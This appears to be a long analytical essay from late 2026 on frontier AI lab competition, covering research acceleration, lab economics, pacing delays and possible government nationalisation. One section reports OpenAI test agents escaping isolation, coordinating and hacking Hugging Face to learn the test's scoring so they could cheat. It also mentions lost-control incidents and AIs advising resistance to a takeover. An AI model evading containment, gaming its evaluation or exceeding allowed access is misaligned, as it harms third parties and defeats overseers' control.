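With the same number of chips, doubling the progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour every month. Cotra estimates a tenfold speed-up, which she calls very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally give a similar figure of about twelve.

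She compares this to researchers living ten days for each day that passes outside. A team ten times as large would achieve less, because its members would spend much of their time coordinating. If she is right, a rival needs a comparable model to match Anthropic's speed-up and can't do it by hiring. OpenAI has one, while most others would have to rent one or use something weaker.

If the speed-up keeps compounding, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That may be too fast, because in the same formula a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only ten times as fast if the stock of chips stays the same. The gain would be smaller still if experiments mattered more than she assumes, and a rival with weaker AI and more chips could then keep up.

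Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch, ask how much AI progress would accelerate if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, worked on it. They argue that both sides of the debate rely on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would help most. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, notes that there are economic models in which many years of progress happen in months.

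In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how fast AI would progress once it had fully automated the software side of AI research, even with no additional chips. They thought there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

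On Epoch's scale, three years of ordinary progress is 42 points. If a leader gained that much in one year, a rival three months behind on the same path would trail by about 10.5 points, or nine months of progress at the ordinary pace. If the leader made ten years of progress in one year, the gap would be about 35 points, or two and a half years at the ordinary pace. The pace wouldn't be steady, so the gap would be even larger when progress was fastest.

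Davidson and Houlden estimate how fast one project could improve. Their estimates make the leader's advantage look enormous, but a rival could go through the same intelligence explosion three months later. Unless the leader can use those three months to stop the rival from following, the estimates don't support the view that one lab pulls away for good.

### What closes the gap

Rivals don't have to discover everything the leader discovered. Knowing that a method works saves them many failed experiments, and a published paper saves even more. But in Epoch's test, even models with knowledge of the published method couldn't fully reproduce its results, so papers probably leave out some of the knowledge needed to make a method work.

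Open-weight developers have become faster at catching up. SemiAnalysis compared models from different years on sets of four tests, giving the best result of each period a score of 100. Open models didn't overtake OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo until Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, about 16 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo went on sale. DeepSeek V3 needed only about seven months to come close to GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. On another index, DeepSeek V3 was nearly ten months behind, which is still well below 16.

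People who change jobs take details that papers leave out to their new employers, though this will matter less as AIs do more of the research. Spies can steal the same details or the model weights, and a stolen model that could do research would also give the thief part of the leader's research speed-up.

A rival can also imitate a model it can't copy, by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. Stanford researchers trained a model called Alpaca this way in 2023, spending less than $600 and using 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. Later that year, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al.) found that models trained this way copied the original's style much better than its factual accuracy. Imitation probably works better for a developer that already has a strong model. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that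 DeepSeek had imitated its models this way.

Rivals can imitate only models they can use, so a leader can block imitation by keeping its best model inside the company. It would then lose sales, which pay for its chips. A lab that does most of its research with AI might accept that loss for a few months, but it would need patient investors to do so for years.

The leaders will probably publish less, release models later and depend less on people who might leave, so their lead over other companies is likely to grow. Anthropic and OpenAI are harder to rank against each other, because both have excellent models, large supplies of chips and strong reasons to keep secrets. There is perhaps a 20% chance that one lab will be more than six months ahead of all the others when AI research stops needing people.

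### When the leader slows itself down

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. The announcement followed Amodei's September call for slower AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

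*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial." By his account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. He says these companies are also rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project thinks the effect on research will be far smaller. Its model suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland (2026) thinks is a slight underestimate, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The expected effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, including smaller experiments that will improve the eventual training run, and because pretraining is only one way to make a model better.

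Both views could be right, since they concern different things. If Anthropic's next product arrives six weeks late, customers may go to OpenAI in the meantime. But at 28 points a year on Epoch's index, three days of lost progress amounts to about 0.2 points, too little for anyone to notice.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect than the six-week delay because it would slow down every round of improvement. He estimates that if Anthropic kept up the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

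According to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a safety-minded company wants to lead because responsible practices spread to competitors more forcefully from the company in front, partly through job candidates who ask for them. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that believes this has reason to give up some of its lead but not all of it, so its voluntary delays will probably stay short. Anthropic is so close to OpenAI that even a two-week delay could decide which company is first to automate its research.

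A law could make all the companies wait at the same time. Amodei proposes an initial period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help develop its successors, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Lifland estimates that this rule would postpone a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. American labs would keep roughly their present order, but Chinese labs would gain about two months on them unless China adopted the same rule. Lifland would go much further. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. That is far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China.

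## Do the costs leave room for one developer or several?

If customers won't pay enough to cover several companies' costs of developing frontier AI, some labs will be unable to afford the next model and will drop out, even if their research matches the leader's. In the extreme case, frontier AI would be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Water supply is the usual example, because a second set of pipes under the same street would double the cost of the pipes without supplying any more water.

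### Why one developer could be cheaper than two

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, take the formal definition from the economist William Baumol. If *C*(*q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *q*, a market is a natural monopoly when splitting the output between two firms always costs more:

*C*(*q*₁ + *q*₂) < *C*(*q*₁) + *C*(*q*₂)

AI seems to fit this definition. Suppose a developer spends a fixed amount *F* to create a model, then *c* on chips and electricity for each task it does. If one developer does all *q* tasks in the market, it spends *F* + *cq*. If two developers split those tasks, they spend 2*F* + *cq* in total, because each has to create its own model.

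The average cost of a task is *F*/*q* + *c*, which falls as the number of tasks, *q*, grows. Suppose the fixed cost *F* were $20 billion a year and the cost *c* of running each task were $1, both invented figures. A developer doing 10 billion tasks a year would spend $3 on each, and one doing 40 billion would spend $1.50. At a price of $2, the larger developer would make a profit and the smaller one would lose $1 on every task.

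Two equally large developers could also both lose money. If customers saw no difference between their models, each would cut its price to win business until the price was close to *c*, and neither would recover *F*. A company that foresees this won't start developing a model. According to *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), training a model is worthwhile only if the margin on each use, multiplied by the model's total lifetime use, covers the training cost.

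A developer has little time to meet that condition with each model. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. *F* is therefore closer to a yearly bill than a single investment. Because customers readily switch to newer models, an old lead also doesn't protect a developer for long.

The saving from having one developer matters less when *F* is small compared with the cost of serving customers. Goldstein and Salib use rough figures for OpenAI of $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to run it. On those figures, a second developer would raise the industry's total cost from $6 billion to $7 billion. Customers might accept that increase in return for lower prices and a choice of models.

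Also, *c* is not always constant. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but every running copy needs chips, and a developer that grows too fast has to rent them at short notice. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Sacra, a research firm, reports that $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute was the main reason Anthropic's margin fell. A rival with spare chips might have served some of those customers more cheaply.

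### Korinek and Vipra's analysis and the replies

In 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek wrote in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that they expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. By the time they revised the paper, 16 labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

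The revision, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), describes two opposing trends. Spending on compute for frontier models had been roughly tripling each year, which reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. But better models attract more customers and do more valuable work, so the market also grows. Korinek and Vipra didn't know whether spending or the market would grow faster.

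They also warn that fierce competition now doesn't rule out a monopoly later. Many companies went into social networks and other online platforms in the 2000s, and most lost money for years in the hope of winning the market. Eventually the money ran out, and the few survivors could charge much more. AI has some of the same features, such as customers who stay with a product out of habit. A general model can also write code, plan holidays and answer medical questions, so its developer can spread *F* over many industries.

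Goldstein and Salib think the comparison with old monopolies fails because followers can catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves about every eight months. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, while DeepSeek V3 was better and cost just over $5 million to train. If the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months, they argue, a second railway could soon have competed with the first. They also doubt that having more users gives a lab a decisive advantage, because reinforcement learning relies more on well-designed practice tasks than on users' data.

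They are probably right that customers will have a choice of good models. But a company that is always six months behind doesn't develop frontier models, so this doesn't settle whether several companies will. Competition from cheaper models might even reduce the number of companies at the frontier. If a free model can do what last spring's best model did, the leaders can charge a premium only for what their newest models add, and they need that premium to pay for the next ones.

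*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes an extreme scenario in which the cost of a frontier training run rises from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030, while the cost of matching the previous frontier falls to about $5 million. Frontier models become an expensive product that only a minority of customers need.

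Comparing the training cost with sales also understates the cost of the frontier. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Goldstein and Salib attribute the labs' losses mostly to investment in research and growth. But a rival must also pay for research to stay at the frontier, so much of that spending belongs in *F*.

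### How many developers could the market support?

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that frontier developers together earn $100 billion a year after the cost of serving their customers. If each must spend $20 billion a year on research and training to stay at the frontier, this margin supports at most five developers. If the necessary spending then grows 2.5-fold each year while the margin only doubles, the margin supports at most four developers after one year and one after five.

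| Years from now | Total margin | Spending per developer | Most developers the margin supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 billion | $20 billion | 5 |
| 1 | $200 billion | $50 billion | 4 |
| 2 | $400 billion | $125 billion | 3 |
| 3 | $800 billion | $312.5 billion | 2 |
| 5 | $3,200 billion | $1,953 billion | 1 |

After three years, the market is eight times as large, but it supports only two developers because their costs are more than fifteen times as high. After eight years, it can't support even one. If the two growth rates were swapped, the market could support nine developers after three years.

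The market could support at most five developers at the start, and possibly fewer. If the leader took $60 billion of the margin, the remaining $40 billion would support two others, for a total of three. A price war that cut the total margin to $60 billion would also leave room for only three. *Power Couple?* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model with two AI developers, where only one remains if market revenue is too low.

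### What the labs earned and spent in 2026

The third-quarter figures come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | Almost 50% | About 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | $10.9 billion loss | About $2.5 billion profit |

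Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are difficult to compare because the companies count them differently. When a customer buys access to Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue. It lists the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer paid $100 and the cloud company kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI might report $80 for the same sale.

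This choice can make a large difference. In October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Axios reported that the higher figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

Profit figures avoid that problem because the cloud company's share cancels out, but they depend on which costs a company excludes. OpenAI's adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that cites The Wall Street Journal. The loss was about $13.5 billion with that pay included. Anthropic's adjusted profit also excludes stock-based pay, along with about $2 billion for matching charitable donations. Without those adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million.

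Nearly all of the $80 billion loss that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026 came from revaluing notes that investors could convert into shares, so the loss is a poor measure of the company's costs. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in those six months, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

On the adjusted figures, the two leading labs together spent about $8 billion more in the third quarter than customers paid them. Much of that money went on growth that may pay off later, so the gap doesn't mean the market has room for only one developer. The trend matters more, and it differs between the companies. OpenAI's adjusted costs rose by about a quarter while its revenue rose by half. For each dollar it spent on compute, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents at the end of 2025, $2.08 in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third.

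### Training runs, data centres and chips

Estimates of what the largest training runs cost vary widely. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts training programmes for this year's frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars, well below the $1.5 billion in the *Memory Scarcity* scenario. The paper also cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of the final run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Even $1.5 billion would be about 7% of what OpenAI spent last quarter. Salaries, experiments and the chips that serve customers cost far more than the final run.

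Data centres are the largest expense. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the largest one operating in September 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2, had about 0.95 gigawatts for its computing equipment. Tully writes that chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost.

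A lab can rent a data centre, but the owner will usually want a long contract. Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own buildings and equipment in the first half of the year, but Tully counts $630 billion in its contracts for computing capacity. Mowshowitz's total is higher, at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of Tully's total, or $441 billion, so it would have to keep paying for frontier-scale computing capacity even if its sales disappointed.

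Much of this spending becomes profit for Nvidia. Its sales doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, and it made a net profit of $65.3 billion, Xinhua reported in November. That profit is more than double the combined quarterly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Competition among chipmakers could therefore make frontier development much cheaper. Google already avoids paying Nvidia's prices for some of its chips by designing its own.

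In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Spending has probably grown more slowly, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. Nvidia's sales, a rough guide to spending, only doubled. In the invented example, if spending doubled each time the margin did, there would be room for five developers indefinitely.

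The supply of chips also limits how long training runs can keep growing at their past rate. Korinek and Vipra cite a rate of about fourfold a year for frontier training compute. If one developer needed 10% of the world's new chips today and its needs kept growing that fast, it would need about 40% in three years, leaving enough for only one competitor of the same size. Growth in training runs will probably slow before that happens.

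So far, the market has mostly grown faster than the costs. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year, and Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. Anthropic's growth has slowed, but even 47% a quarter, if it continued, would more than quadruple its revenue in a year. The 2026 figures therefore look better for several developers than the invented example does, though they cover only one exceptional year.

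### What keeps several developers alive

Google doesn't need its AI lab to make a profit. Its annual revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, most of it from advertising, and falling behind in AI could endanger that business. Meta is in a similar position. A rich parent company can fund a lab for years after an independent one would have run out of money, though SpaceX's decision to rent out its chips shows that a parent may eventually find a better use for them than its own lab.

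OpenAI has no such parent, but its investors have played the same role. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that in November the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had recently completed the first $11 billion of the round. That $11 billion is about one quarter's adjusted operating loss. Investors might accept such losses because they expect enormous profits once weaker competitors give up.

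Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. Jing warns that this gives it a motive to favor them when chips are scarce, although there is no public evidence that it does so. But Nvidia could not charge as much if it had only one or two large customers, so it probably has good reason to keep more labs in business.

Many customers also want a second supplier. Export controls took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June, which showed the risk of relying entirely on Anthropic. But switching can be expensive. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a company that learns to adapt one developer's AI more cheaply as it gains experience, which makes a competitor's AI less attractive. Customers can also protect themselves with just two suppliers, so this demand does little to help a developer in fifth place.

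Specialisation can support more firms, but few of them will be frontier developers. A company can make a good business from a small model that runs on phones while spending far less than *F*. Among the leaders, OpenAI's focus on consumers used to reduce its competition with Anthropic, but that is changing. OpenAI has cut its prices and now gets more than half of its revenue from businesses.

Open-weight releases keep many developers close to the frontier, because others can build on each new model. Korinek and Vipra argue that Meta entered the market late and could only matter in it by giving away its early Llama models. But open-weight releases also reduce what the leaders can charge, which may leave fewer companies at the frontier itself.

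Costs are also unlikely to limit the whole world to one developer. China's government wouldn't let its economy and army depend on an American supplier, however much a second developer cost.

### Which cost trends favour which outcome

Labs are most likely to merge if the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than the margin but one or two developers can still make a profit. In the third year of the invented example, a merger that eliminated one developer's research and training would save up to $312.5 billion a year. A lab's long contracts could attract a buyer while chips are scarce, but they could also deter one, because if demand fell, the buyer would owe hundreds of billions of dollars under contracts it no longer wanted.

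Government funding becomes more likely if private money can't support even one developer at the pace officials want. That could happen if costs rise too fast or if investors lose patience in a slump. In a slump, a government could buy chips and perhaps a whole lab cheaply, but it would have less reason to if AI had disappointed. A government that can accept being a year behind has a much cheaper option, because a determined state can always build last year's model, as *Sovereign by necessity?* points out.

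For new firms to reach the frontier, the cost of developing the best models has to fall relative to what customers will pay. Cheaper chips would help, as would a training method that needed far fewer of them. The falling cost of copying last year's best models helps a start-up sell a useful product, but not catch up with the leading developers.

AI that can do research could raise or lower costs. It would save on researchers' salaries, but a lab could turn almost any amount of extra compute into more research, so its rivals might have to spend more to keep up. The same AI could also do a much larger share of the economy's work, which would increase the margin. There is perhaps a 10% chance that costs alone will leave the United States with a single frontier developer by 2030. There is a much higher chance, probably above half, that they will force at least one of today's weaker labs to stop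 developing frontier AI.

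## Would governments have the reason and the power to take over?

Investors are still paying for frontier AI, so cost alone gives the US government little reason to take over a lab, but an emergency might. Aschenbrenner expects Washington to neglect AI until something frightens it and then to move within weeks, as it did over Covid. Two events in 2026 were early tests of that idea. In July OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and in December the public learned that unreleased models had found flaws in the mathematics that protects parts of the internet.

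### After the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat. OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

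Federal officials did little in public. Two days after OpenAI announced the break-in, the White House was "monitoring" it (Revell, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The FBI declined to comment (Combs, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, 2026). Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last, on her blog Planned Obsolescence. But the agents reached only five customer datasets, and the government might react more strongly to an attack that did more damage, such as shutting down a hospital network.

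California went further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November for creating a "public nuisance", a legal term for interfering with rights that a whole community shares. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 to the public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

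Bonta wants $2,500 from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company, for every violation of the state's unfair competition law. At $5,000 per violation, it would take two million violations to equal one quarter's revenue for OpenAI. The court orders he wants could matter more. A judge could make OpenAI change how it tests its agents, and could keep checking that it complied. Such an order would restrict dangerous practices, but OpenAI would still choose which models to build.

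### After the discoveries in cryptography

Federal officials reacted much more strongly to the discoveries in cryptography. According to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December, both companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly told the US government. They then consulted officials about what to disclose and when. They have not published their methods. The newer "post-quantum" encryption standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the flaws.

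*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs had been discussing their progress with the government since the summer. What they reported alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, partly because China might steal the work. The administration asked the labs to pause. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did so, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. One of the two people said Anthropic had been holding off since October.

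The NSA is considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency might see any important result first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and eventually failed. It may find the new rules easier to enforce because only a few companies have the models that matter.

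In June, officials held back two of Anthropic's finished models. They have now gone further and stopped a line of research inside three competing labs, apparently just by asking. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime.

The government's public tone was far gentler. On 2 December the NSA and two other offices said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" and praised their partnership with the companies. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on the same day the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch to new encryption. Three days later Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo,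 Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

The episode gave officials a good reason to want control of the labs, since a private company had found something that could endanger banks and armies, but it also showed them that they could get much of that control without a takeover. Sam Altman said the government was right to decide how such research should proceed. Anthropic and OpenAI were less accommodating in their statement, which cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If a lab resumed the work for that reason, officials would have to decide whether to use force.

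### What a president could lawfully seize

The Fifth Amendment lets the federal government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation", which courts usually measure by market value. Compensation is based on what the owner has lost, so Anthropic's shareholders couldn't demand more on the grounds that their company had become vital to national defence. Courts also generally ignore changes in value caused by the planned taking itself, so officials couldn't pay less by announcing a takeover to drive down the share price.

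The president needs legal authority as well as money to take over. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills hours before a strike was due to begin. He argued that the army couldn't do without steel. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to seize the mills.

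Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to such cases. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered a power to seize factories in labour disputes in 1947 and decided against it. Congress has never voted on whether a president may seize an AI lab, so a seizure today might fall into Jackson's uncertain middle group. A president would have a much stronger legal case if Congress first passed a law authorising the seizure.

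The Defense Production Act once let presidents requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A section of the Selective Service Act of 1948 that is still in force might help the government. It lets the president take possession of a plant, for fair compensation, if the owner refuses certain military orders. The order must be for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. Government lawyers could argue that a military version of Claude qualified, but they would also have to argue that a model is an "article" or "material". Anthropic would certainly contest both points.

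Seizing Anthropic's own facilities would give the government little computing power, because the company rents most of what it uses. SpaceX owns the chips in Colossus 1, and Amazon and Google own others. To use the rented chips, the government would also have to take over Anthropic's contracts or seize those companies' data centres.

The Supreme Court ruled in the steel case just under eight weeks after the seizure, and Truman then gave the mills back. A court could also order the government to give back a lab, but it couldn't be sure that officials had kept no copy of the weights. Officials who expected to lose in court might still think eight weeks was long enough to make one.

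Copying the weights might be the cheapest kind of takeover. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government would probably owe compensation for the copy. It would owe much less than the price of the company if it kept the copy secret and let the lab continue selling access. But the copy would soon be out of date, and a government without researchers could not develop a successor.

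A rule that only restricts what a company does with its property usually isn't a taking that requires compensation, even if the company loses money. Officials can therefore delay a model's release without paying the developer, while buying the company would cost trillions.

### The price of a leading lab

The table compares the federal government's spending, about $7 trillion a year, with the price of the two leading labs. The December figure for Anthropic assumes about 18 billion shares priced 45% above the offer price.

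| Purchase | Price | Share of a year's federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its first day's closing price | $1.75 trillion | 25% |
| Anthropic, at its price on 4 December | About $2.2 trillion | 31% |
| OpenAI, at November's reported valuation | $1.25 trillion | 18% |
| Both labs, at the latest prices | About $3.4 trillion | 49% |

These sums would frighten politicians, but the government would borrow the money, so the yearly cost would be much smaller. At 4% interest, borrowing $2.2 trillion would cost about $88 billion a year, roughly a tenth of US defence spending. In return, the government would own a company, and it could sell the shares later. Congress approved sums of this size during the Covid emergency.

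A government that bought Anthropic would have to pay more than the purchase price. Anthropic still loses money once all its costs are included, so at first it would contribute nothing towards the interest on the purchase. The government would also take on hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts.

The government also couldn't get control of Anthropic just by buying shares on the stock exchange, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep their special voting shares. Congress would have to pass a law to take those two shares. Neither has any claim on profits, and nobody knows what price a court would put on them.

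### Could officials keep the researchers and run the work?

The US government can buy a company, but the Constitution forbids forced labour, so it can't make the employees stay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within days. A hostile government takeover could easily provoke a similar revolt. The compensation would make employees more likely to leave, because those with shares would have enough cash to retire.

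Federal pay would be another obstacle. Most civil servants can't earn a basic salary much above $200,000, a small fraction of what a leading lab offers its best researchers. The government has long avoided this problem by having contractors run Los Alamos and most of the other national laboratories, so their scientists aren't civil servants and can earn more. A nationalised Anthropic could work the same way, with much the same managers. It would then be a lot like the private company, except that officials could tell it what to build.

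The government might lose more people over security clearances than over low pay, because so many of the labs' researchers come from abroad. If the NSA extended its proposed rule from code-breaking to all frontier research, it would have to approve a great many exceptions or exclude much of the workforce.

Lack of skill is a more lasting problem. VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with both the expertise and the staff to test the best models thoroughly. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters. But testing a model for dangerous abilities is different from training a better one, and nothing public suggests that the NSA has trained a frontier model.

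The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how difficult even the easier job can be. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Officials placed in charge of a lab would face the same volume of material every day and would probably depend on the lab's own staff and models to find out what was happening.

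Both problems shrink as AI takes over the research. A government that seized a lab once AI had fully taken over the research would need only the lab's weights and chips, a few people who knew how to operate them, and some assurance that the AIs would obey their new owners. A late takeover would therefore be the easiest to staff. But by then the lab would be more valuable, and AIs might be advising its executives on how to resist.

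China's government faces fewer of these obstacles. In November 2020 it stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares worth about $37 billion, two days before trading was due to start, and no court was going to overrule it. Beijing could probably combine Moonshot, Alibaba's AI lab and DeepSeek within months. But it would risk losing the competition that has kept their models close to the American ones, which may be why it hasn't tried.

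### Nationalise the labs or ban superintelligence?

Calls for public ownership now come from people who agree on little else. Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to partial government ownership by June, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants full government ownership, and in October he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to oligarchs (*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman, 2026).

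Ackerman's complaint is mostly about trust. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and another who resigned because he thought the labs were gambling with people's lives. Ackerman thinks the public can't tell whether the labs believe this and build the technology anyway or exaggerate to attract investors, and that neither is acceptable.

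Ackerman also attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted, under which regulators could block a model that might kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. He calls this permission to kill up to 50, which is unfair, because a threshold for banning a product in advance doesn't excuse smaller harms. His point about trust is better, but it supports outside control more clearly than public ownership. If a lab has a 10% chance of killing everyone, transferring it to the Pentagon doesn't make its model safer. And the agency best able to supervise a nationalised lab would be the NSA, whose mass surveillance he helped to expose through his reporting on Edward Snowden's leaks for the Guardian.

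Opposition also comes from several directions. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Thierer argues that every major change in technology produces calls for central management or public ownership, always in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocks Republicans who used to call Democrats socialists and now welcome government stakes in companies. The labs' shareholders, who since November have included many ordinary savers, would object too.

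Sanders also has a more drastic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developing frontier AI would be illegal, so no one would replace the labs, but private companies could still sell weaker AI.

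The magazine Reason objected in November, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that the ban's definitions would cover systems people already use. That could be a drafting error, but a narrower definition would let labs build systems that fall just short of it. An American ban also wouldn't bind China, though supporters can answer that the US would be in a better position to negotiate a treaty if it had stopped than if it were still racing.

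Congress is unlikely to pass either nationalisation or a ban soon. Trump could veto a ban until January 2029, and his officials regard losing the race as the greater danger. Casar has already made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban would affect who develops frontier AI next just as much as a full one, because a company that obeyed it could never reach the point where AI research no longer needs people.

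Regulation has better prospects than government ownership, and a government that could block dangerous models would have less need to own the companies building them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with that power. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a licence before a model is released. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

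### The takeover in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes how the US government might gain control of the leading American AI company, the fictional OpenBrain, without any single dramatic decision. The table compares the scenario's main political steps with what has happened so far.

| Date in the scenario | What happens | Position in December 2026 |
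|---|---|---|
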